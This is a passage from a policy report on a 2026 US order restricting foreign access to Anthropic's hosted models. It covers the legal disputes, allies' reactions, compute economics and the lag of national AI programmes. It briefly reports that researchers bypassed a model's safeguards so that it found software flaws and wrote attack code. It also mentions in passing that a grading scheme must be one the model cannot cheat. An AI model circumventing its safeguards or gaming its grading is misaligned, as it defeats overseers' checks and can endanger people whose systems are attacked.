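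The exemption of 26 June covered the organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. A French engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French bank in Paris could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 organisations, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

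Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that four days later Lutnick announced that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion and that neither model needed a licence any longer. Anthropic had committed to give government testers early access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It restored Fable 5 first on its own services. It could promise customers of the three clouds only that it would restore the model there as quickly as possible.

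From 30 June the letter no longer prevented foreign Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5, but the National Law Review still described the model in July as limited to approved US institutions, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad. The remaining restriction seemed to rest on an understanding between the company and the government, which is harder for a foreign customer to see or challenge than a licence requirement.

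### Treating access as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to a Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is the military-intelligence rule in the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

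Both powers apply only if there was an export, and lawyers doubt that there was one. When an official at a foreign ministry uses a hosted model to summarise a letter, the weights stay in the provider's data centre and the official learns nothing about how to build the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Industry has relied on that advice ever since, and it is still on the BIS website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

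It is also unclear whether a model legally counts as "technology". The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 covered weights, which can at least be sent as a file. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify one.

The order's reach is also a problem, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries and Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department fairly often sends to chip exporters about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* finds nothing new in the use of such a letter but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

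Members of Congress from both parties raised similar doubts. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four of them asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this question at a hearing in July, saying there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

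Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, also sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers and interfered with the company's contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls about a week later, which left the suit with little to overturn. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS keeps to its new reading of the law, it could apply the same treatment to any company that sells AI-driven cloud services to foreigners.

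### How good the security case was

The US government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic said the technique was narrow. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models found the same flaws. One of these models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which is outside the US government's control.

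There are other accounts of what prompted the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. It also mentions a theory that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

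The security case was stronger than much of the reaction suggested. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. If officials heard that the safeguards had a hole, they had some reason to act before they knew how big it was. Anthropic also accepts that someone will probably find a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but says the concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis in the public record.

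Hoefer gives the best argument for acting early, which is that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. This argument is strong for weights but weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can repair the safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic did so in June with a new classifier that, it says, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. But nobody can undo the harm from flaws that attackers find before the repair. That risk could justify a brief pause for all users, but it is a poor reason to restrict access by nationality, since a flaw in the safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal.

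Other critics argued that the order achieved little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that at least four other countries are at or near America's level in hacking and that China already has programs with similar effects to Mythos. He thinks the ban was irrelevant and the danger overstated. The strong results of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August suggest he was right that the order could not deny China much for long. They fit less well with his view that the danger was overstated, because the model makes similar abilities available to anyone with a server.

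Although Lutnick cited diversion to justify the controls, Anthropic got them lifted by improving its safeguards and promising closer cooperation. The order therefore worked in practice as a control on dangerous capability. The US government had not accused its allies France or Japan of diversion, and neither country's government could have done anything to meet the conditions for lifting the controls.

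### The allies' response

The shutdown mainly damaged allies' confidence in American suppliers. Most customers probably lost little in practical terms, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and they could go back to Opus 4.8. Few organisations are likely to have come to rely on Fable 5 in that time, although Legion told the court that the model was integral to its platform. Cyber defenders outside the United States lost more, because they did not regain access to Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned.

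G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Macron warned that American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to WOKV. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology (The State of AI, *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*).

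The European Commission accepted that powerful models may need restrictions but objected to Europe being treated like everyone else. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters. The timing was awkward. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses AI as a weapon against its allies. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was milder, saying it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models.

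At the summit, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Macron expected progress within weeks. Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of 26 June, but the organisations he approved were American.

Anthropic updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes on Mondaq. The June shutdown cut off Americans along with everyone else, which created pressure at home to end it. If providers learn to sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners. That would disrupt American customers much less, and the government might find the order easier to keep in place.

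### Products sold as free of export controls

Competitors quickly saw an opportunity. On 13 June, the day after the letter, Z.ai's founder announced GLM-5.2 under the heading "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that the model had no downloadable weights or published benchmarks at that point, and advised readers not to move important work to it. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. It promised "no regional limits" in its description of the model, which SemiAnalysis quotes. Within a week GLM-5.2 led the rankings of openly available models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

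Z.ai could not promise as much for later versions. Beijing was considering restrictions in July and had already met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about them, according to a Reuters report cited by Forkast.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Fugu is a language model trained to manage other models. It chooses which models should work on a request, divides up the task and combines their answers. If one provider withdraws, Fugu sends the work to other models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* reports scores close to those of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. The scores for rival models are their providers' own figures.

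Fugu protects its customers against losing any one supplier, but it is still exposed to export controls. According to Pokee AI's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu*, Fugu calls models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which a letter like the one of 12 June could also cover. If Washington restricted several American providers at once, Fugu would have only the remaining models to call. Sakana's plans to add open-weight models and more of its own suggest it is aware of this risk.

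There is little evidence that customers switched. Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order, according to Fortune (2026), but the letter arrived on Friday evening, too late to affect much of that week's traffic, and Chinese models had been gaining for more than a year. Digital Today reports that more companies were considering Chinese open models they had once ruled out for security or political reasons, but doesn't say how many adopted one. Lewis writes that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, also without giving figures. The shutdown may have changed companies' contingency plans more than their use of models, since a firm can sign up a second provider as a precaution and still send most of its work to the first.

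### Releases under the June executive order

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under it, federal agencies are to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

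OpenAI was the first large developer to release a model in this way after the shutdown. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks, and Axios reports that the company did not consider such reviews sustainable.

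The framework is legally voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to take part. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer ignores the order's procedure, and that companies now know this. The events of June had already shown what those tools were.

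For dependent states, staged release means the US government helps decide who gets a new model first. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a ministry that uses the model to summarise letters, but it matters more to a foreign bank or power company when the model is good at finding software flaws, because others may find the flaws in the company's systems before the company can.

By the end of 2026 the public models were widely available again. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and sells it directly and through all three clouds, for a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Organisations in cyber security and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards. Much less is public about the rules for government review. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026)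 reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so foreign customers could not find out how Washington would decide on the next model.

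## Chips, rented computing power and the cost of a national model

A state that wants a model no foreign provider can switch off needs computing power, whether it downloads the weights or trains its own model. It can buy chips or rent time on someone else's. Either option gives it more control than a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, but most of the chips are Nvidia's, and training a frontier model costs many times more than running one.

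### Buying chips and renting them

The same AI chips can run a finished model, fine-tune it or train a new one, but these jobs differ in how many chips they need and for how long. A single eight-chip server can run Kimi K3. Fine-tuning a smaller model on local data may take a few servers for days, while training a model from scratch takes a whole cluster for months.

South Korea's SK Telecom bought its own chips to train A.X K1, according to CNAS. For a single model it would have been much cheaper to rent them. Even if all 1,536 chips had run for the whole 73 days, the job would have come to

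1,536 chips × 73 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.7 million chip-hours.

Renting the computing power at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $8 million. Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a frontier cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so buying 1,536 chips would cost roughly $46 million to $77 million. At the assumed rent, a $40,000 chip pays for itself after about 18 months of constant use, not counting electricity and staff. Renting therefore suits a developer that trains one model and stops, while buying suits a ministry whose service runs day and night or a company that trains one model after another.

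Buying chips also gives a state more control, because a foreign supplier cannot easily take them back once they are in the state's own building. The state still depends on the United States for replacements and for the next generation, and it may need a licence for either, depending on where it is. This dependence matters because AI chips lose value fast as better ones appear.

A tenant is more exposed, because the cloud company can end the contract or obey a government that orders it to. But renting chips is still safer than using a hosted model. A tenant that has its own copy of the weights can move them to another provider, whereas a customer of Claude has nothing to move. (Whether American law can treat renting out chips as an export is disputed, as it is for hosted models.)

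Putting a data centre on home soil gives a country only limited control over it. Abu Dhabi's government cloud keeps its data inside the emirate, but Oracle operates it. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the partner country in such projects usually decides how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control.

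American companies can also rent computing power from foreign AI developers. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips in Europe, and Microsoft will use some of that capacity for its own cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and Mistral strike multi-billion-dollar deal to build AI infrastructure across Europe*. The deal gives Mistral some bargaining power with Microsoft, though none with Nvidia.

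### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

A developer that can't afford a frontier model today may be able to afford the same model in a year or two. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace this to two kinds of progress. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more operations; they cite an estimate that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years. Algorithms also improve, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given result. They write performance as

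p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns money into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions rise over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the images in a standard test set with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. Suppose a certain level of medical translation takes a $100 million training run today, and efficiency then rises tenfold. A developer with $10 million could then train that translator, but it would still be behind a developer with $100 million, who could train a model that would have cost $1 billion before the improvement.

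Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, then drop the assumption because leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that trend continues, though they think growth may be slowing as power, capital and data run short.

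Besides the final training run, a developer pays for experiments, failed attempts and researchers, whose pay makes up a quarter to a half of development costs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in mid-2026, puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars. Only five companies have been able to spend that much. Money alone is evidently not enough, because according to the essay three of the five have little to show for it.

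### How many years behind

A simple calculation shows how long the access effect takes to work. Suppose a leader trains a model with C_L operations, and algorithms become g times more efficient every year. After T years, the same capability takes only C_L / g^T operations. A follower that can afford C_F operations catches up with that model when

C_L / g^T = C_F, which gives T = ln(C_L / C_F) / ln(g).

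The hard part is g. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of Meta's Llama models that shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute, and found that each unit of the natural logarithm of compute added about 0.168 points. Among frontier models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

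e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

With a sixfold gain each year, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute trails by ln(10) / ln(6) = 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years. A follower with a hundredth trails by about 2.6 years, only twice as long, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio.

Ho and colleagues warn that their estimate is very uncertain, and their results for the three Llama families ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold. Woodward and Rogoyski use an older figure, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level, which is the right measure for a follower. It gets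 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged, and gives a best guess of 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. Commenters objected that results for individual levels ran from about twofold to tens of thousands, and that developers of later models may have tuned them to the benchmarks. The 20-fold figure is therefore probably too high.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a hundredth |
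|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Woodward and Rogoyski | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| 20-fold | LessWrong author's guess | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The formula compares the leader's compute when it trained the model with the follower's compute when it catches up, so a follower whose compute budget grows in the meantime catches up sooner. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute on the same day scores 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points, lower. The frontier rises 0.55 points a year, so a follower that expands as fast as the leader, always keeping a tenth of its compute, is only about 0.7 years behind. If the follower's budget stands still while the leader's triples every year, the follower falls another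 seven months behind each year.

### What the follower has to know

The calculation's most important assumption is that the follower learns the leader's methods as soon as the leader does. If they reach it d years late, the lag becomes

T = d + ln(C_L / C_F) / ln(g),

so a six-month delay turns 1.3 years into 1.8. Pilz and colleagues were already worried about this in 2023. OpenAI had described GPT-2's architecture and data in detail in 2019 and revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's, and they expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees changing jobs.

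The leaders have since become more secretive, and their secrets may have become more valuable. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, according to AP, and believes that much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. A follower can't count on getting a sixfold gain if the developer that found it keeps it secret.

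The calculation also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this, finding that developers at the compute frontier have become more efficient by a factor of tens of thousands in total, while small developers' gains were much closer to the pace of hardware improvement. If a follower's methods improved only as fast as chips do, doubling every two years, a tenth of the compute would put it more than six years behind. The actual lag of open-weight models is far shorter, so this extreme case is wrong for the better-funded followers, though it may fit a university laboratory.

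*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the same finding. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If they had faced a lasting shortage of compute, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A middle power with a fixed number of chips has a strong reason to fund that research, though nobody knows how much it would yield.

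### Mistral as a test case

Mistral is a good test because it has disclosed the size of a training run. It trained Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for two months in its own European data centres, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If Mistral got 40 per cent of that in practice, the run came to

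4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

Leading developers rarely publish their compute figures, so comparing Mistral with them requires an assumption. If a leading model took 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a closed model's weights, then Mistral used a fifth as much compute and the formula gives a lag of about 11 months. If the leader trained its model on 100,000 such chips for two months, Mistral used a twenty-fifth as much and the lag is 1.8 years.

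The smaller figure is more plausible because a leading developer doesn't put all its chips into one training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that OpenAI also needs its chips to serve customers and run experiments. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The public claims about Mistral's Large 4 come mostly from the company. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026), Mistral says the model can compete with the strongest open models anywhere and "significantly" outperforms any from the United States or Europe. It also concedes that the model trails the most advanced systems in some areas, including programming. On a modest reading, Large 4 is about level with GLM-5.2, which CAISI matched to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Mistral previewed Large 4 in October 2026, so it would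 be about ten months behind OpenAI.

That is close to 11 months, but the match is partly luck, because both the leader's compute and Large 4's quality are guesses. A real lag of six or 18 months would not be surprising. The test supports the formula as a rough guide to whether a developer is months or many years behind.

Chinese developers fit this pattern less well. Their open models trail by four to eight months. At a sixfold gain a year, that lag would mean they train with between a third and a half of the leaders' compute, but China as a whole has only about a seventh of America's. Perhaps Chinese laboratories put more of their chips into a few large runs, or catch-up is faster than sixfold. The laboratories may also have learned from American models' outputs, as the House committees allege.

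### What the national programmes have bought

Governments and national champions have committed very different sums to AI, and most of the largest are still plans. Most of the figures in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski's survey and CNAS's index.

| Programme | Money | Chips or power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Over 4,000 chips in a government cloud; framework for a 5-gigawatt campus | Falcon |
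| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | Over $100 billion planned | Target of 2.2 gigawatts | Arabic-language models |
| European Union | About €30 billion for seven gigafactories | About 100,000 chips each in earlier plans | None from the gigafactories |
| South Korea (SK Telecom) | Not disclosed | Up to 1,536 chips for one model | A.X K1 |
| Japan | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment | Domestic compute as a fallback | Domestic models as a fallback |
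| India | About $1.1 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | Four new infrastructure programmes in early 2026 | Sarvam, Param2 |
| France (Mistral, a private firm) | €3 billion raised in September 2026 | 13,800-chip cluster in France | Large 4 |

The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans for hardware. A five-gigawatt campus could hold roughly three to four million chips if each needed as much power as a chip in a typical 2026 cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, so the campus would cost around $200 billion, more than the UAE's reported AI investment so far. The UAE also accepted limits on its cooperation with China and agreed to match what it builds at home with investment in data centres in the United States.

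HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, is also spending heavily while following American rules. If Saudi Arabia and the UAE build what they have announced, the Gulf will have plenty of compute to run models and rent out. It is less clear whether the Gulf will train good models, since the UAE's Falcon started earlier than most national models and is still not among the leaders.

The EU's plans for gigafactories, large computing centres run by European-led consortia, keep changing. Woodward and Rogoyski describe four or five, but by November 2026 the number was seven, at a total cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is just over €4 billion each, about the price of a 100,000-chip cluster. Seven clusters of that size would together have more chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, but a developer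 would have to link several of them to match Colossus 2 in a single training run. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

South Korea has built a working model while spending far less. SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 on about ten trillion tokens, and the model uses 33 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the estimate for Mistral Large 4. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of that size could match Large 4 about 1.3 years after Mistral trained it.

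Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, find that India has made a start on data, compute and rules but has less control over models. They treat this as a problem of balance. In their planning model, a country's control over its models depends on what it spends on them and on the product of its data and compute, so building data centres adds little without good training data. They also warn that a model can become less sovereign after launch, as updates and connections to outside services reintroduce foreign dependence.

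Mistral is the exception because it is a private company with a global business. Investors led by Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund put in the €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to the company's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expects the money to give it compute "very comparable" to that of the Chinese laboratories, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. Mistral has also invested €1.2 billion in Swedish data centres. On 29 October it released its latest model for download, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). This is probably the most useful result for European governments of any programme in the table, and private capital funded most of it.

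The programmes' reliance on foreign companies has eased slightly. The share of projects in CNAS's index that disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, fell from about 70 per cent in April to 63 per cent in August, and roughly half of the projects added since January disclosed none. Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects also fell, from 52 per cent in an earlier edition of the index (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026) to 45 per cent. Some of these declines may reflect what governments choose to disclose, since a project with no declared partner can still run on Nvidia chips.

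Announcements are also a poor guide to working capacity. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

### Running a model at home and training one

Control over running a model costs much less than control over training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure to run open-weight or licensed models for a state's government and critical industries costs tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They put fine-tuning a model for a national language at single-digit millions, and staff who can test, adapt and operate these systems at tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the cost figures come from consultancies' websites.

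In 2026, a single frontier model's training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cluster costs billions. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that frontier training is out of reach for states that start with little. They add that most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure come from running models, although most of the announced money is for training them.

Export controls on chips also delay an ally's models only slightly, but they greatly limit how widely it can use them. If a control halves a developer's compute, its lag grows by ln(2) / ln(6) years under the formula, or less than five months. Halving the chips a state has for running models immediately cuts the number of users it can serve by about half.

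Training a general-purpose model from scratch is hard to justify on quality alone. The best open-weight models trail the leader by half a year. Assuming a sixfold yearly gain, a national developer would need about 40 per cent of the leader's compute to match that. No dependent state has a developer on that scale, so most national model projects with a disclosed base adapt someone else's weights.

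Yet the number of from-scratch projects has more than doubled since the end of 2024, to 21 in June 2026. CNAS attributes this to fear of being cut off. The fear is reasonable, because Chinese developers could stop publishing weights at any time. A state that has trained one model has people who know how to train another. That expertise may be worth the few million dollars a modest training run costs, as long as the state doesn't expect the model to compete with Claude.

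### What a trailing model can do

Whether a two-year lag matters depends on the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, separate measures of performance on which followers eventually draw level from measures on which they never do. Let P(C) be the performance that C operations of effective compute can buy. The leader's compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a. They call a measure "meek" if

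P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞,

so that the gap disappears in the long run even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. Any measure with a maximum is meek, since both models end up close to the top. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is very slow indeed. They call the rest "mighty".

Summarising hospital letters is a meek task, because once a model gets nearly every letter right, a better one adds little. A ministry would be foolish to pay billions for the difference. Ticino's translations of confidential documents are similar. Woodward and Rogoyski list routine work in cyber defence that doesn't need a frontier model either, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which software to patch first.

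A small difference in error rates matters more on longer tasks. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A follower with equally good methods but roughly a hundredth of the leader's compute therefore makes about twice as many mistakes. If the leader fails on 1 per cent of steps and the follower on 2 per cent, users will hardly notice the difference on a single step. But on a job with 100 independent steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the leader succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the follower 13 per cent. The follower can improve every year and still be at a disadvantage on the longest jobs that anyone attempts.

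A small difference between models matters more when their users compete. Pilz and colleagues point to fields such as algorithmic trading, where all the value comes from beating an opponent. Finding software flaws is partly competitive too, because a flaw is worth most to whoever finds it first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That would also protect a country with a trailing model, as long as the leading developers share their fixes.

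Woodward and Rogoyski think that models behind the frontier give a state a minimum level of capability but not parity, so even a state that invests sensibly in its own models will want access to American ones for its cyber defenders.

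## Researchers, publications and training on other models' outputs

A state with chips and money still needs people who know how to train a model. In the lag formula, d is the delay before a follower learns the leader's methods. Followers can shorten this delay by reading what others publish, hiring people who have already trained large models, and training their own models on the outputs of better ones.

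### What publications leave out

Papers, code and technical reports contain the field's written knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. The need for it is also a familiar obstacle in weapons programmes. Building a model takes both kinds of knowledge, in proportions that differ at each stage.

The basic design of language models is almost entirely public. Nearly all of them are variants of the transformer, which eight Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. A good engineer can write a working one from published code in a few days. The methods for running a finished model are also well documented, and free software is available to do it.

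Preparing the training text is harder to copy, because a developer has to find the right mixture for its own model through many small experiments, and few companies publish theirs. Removing duplicates and poor-quality pages is widely known to help. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, credits this kind of work for the results of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open American model comparable with xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite having nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

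Experience matters a great deal during a large training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. Each time, someone had to find the fault and restart from a saved copy. Sometimes a model's error rate climbs for no obvious reason, and the team has to judge whether to wait, slow the learning down or go back to an earlier copy. Meta's published logbook for an older model, OPT-175B, gives outsiders some idea of these decisions, but an Indian or Korean team can't learn from it how its own cluster will fail.

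Post-training is hard to copy because its methods are new and companies guard them. A developer has to design tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for its model, and find a way to grade them that the model can't cheat. Z.ai's big improvement between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came from post-training.

Companies are also publishing less. According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models in 2020 were released with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, 80 of 95 came without training code and only four had open-source code. American export rules didn't require this secrecy, since they exempt research that scientists ordinarily publish. Companies' commercial decisions limit what followers can read far more than the government does. Patents spread knowledge too slowly to replace the missing publications, because most AI patents get their first citation two to three years after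 publication, while open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year.

### Where researchers train and work

The best-known survey of AI researchers came from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It covered people who published at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, in 2019 and 2022. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference. Half of the authors began their studies in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, while the share who began in the United States fell from 20 to 12 per cent. About 37 per cent now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones.

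American institutions still rely heavily on people from abroad. About 35 per cent of the authors at these institutions have a Chinese first degree, the same share as have an American one. But authors with Chinese first degrees are now more likely to stay in China. Roughly a third had done so in 2019, compared with 68 per cent in 2025.

The Economist acknowledges that conference papers are an imperfect measure. Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work at companies that keep their results secret. An engineer who can keep a training run going on 100,000 chips may not have published anything for years.

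The AI Index uses a different source, the data firm Zeki, which identifies people outside China by the research, datasets and models they produce. The table shows Zeki's 2025 figures alongside each country's share of the NeurIPS authors, calculated from The Economist's counts. Net flow is the 12-month rolling average of arrivals minus departures.

| Country | AI authors and inventors (Zeki) | Net flow (Zeki) | Share of NeurIPS authors working there |
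|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | 32% |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 | 0.5% |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | 4% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | 2% |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 | 2% |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.8 | 4% |
| UAE | 3,090 | +2.6 | 0.5% |
| China | Not covered | Not covered | 37% |

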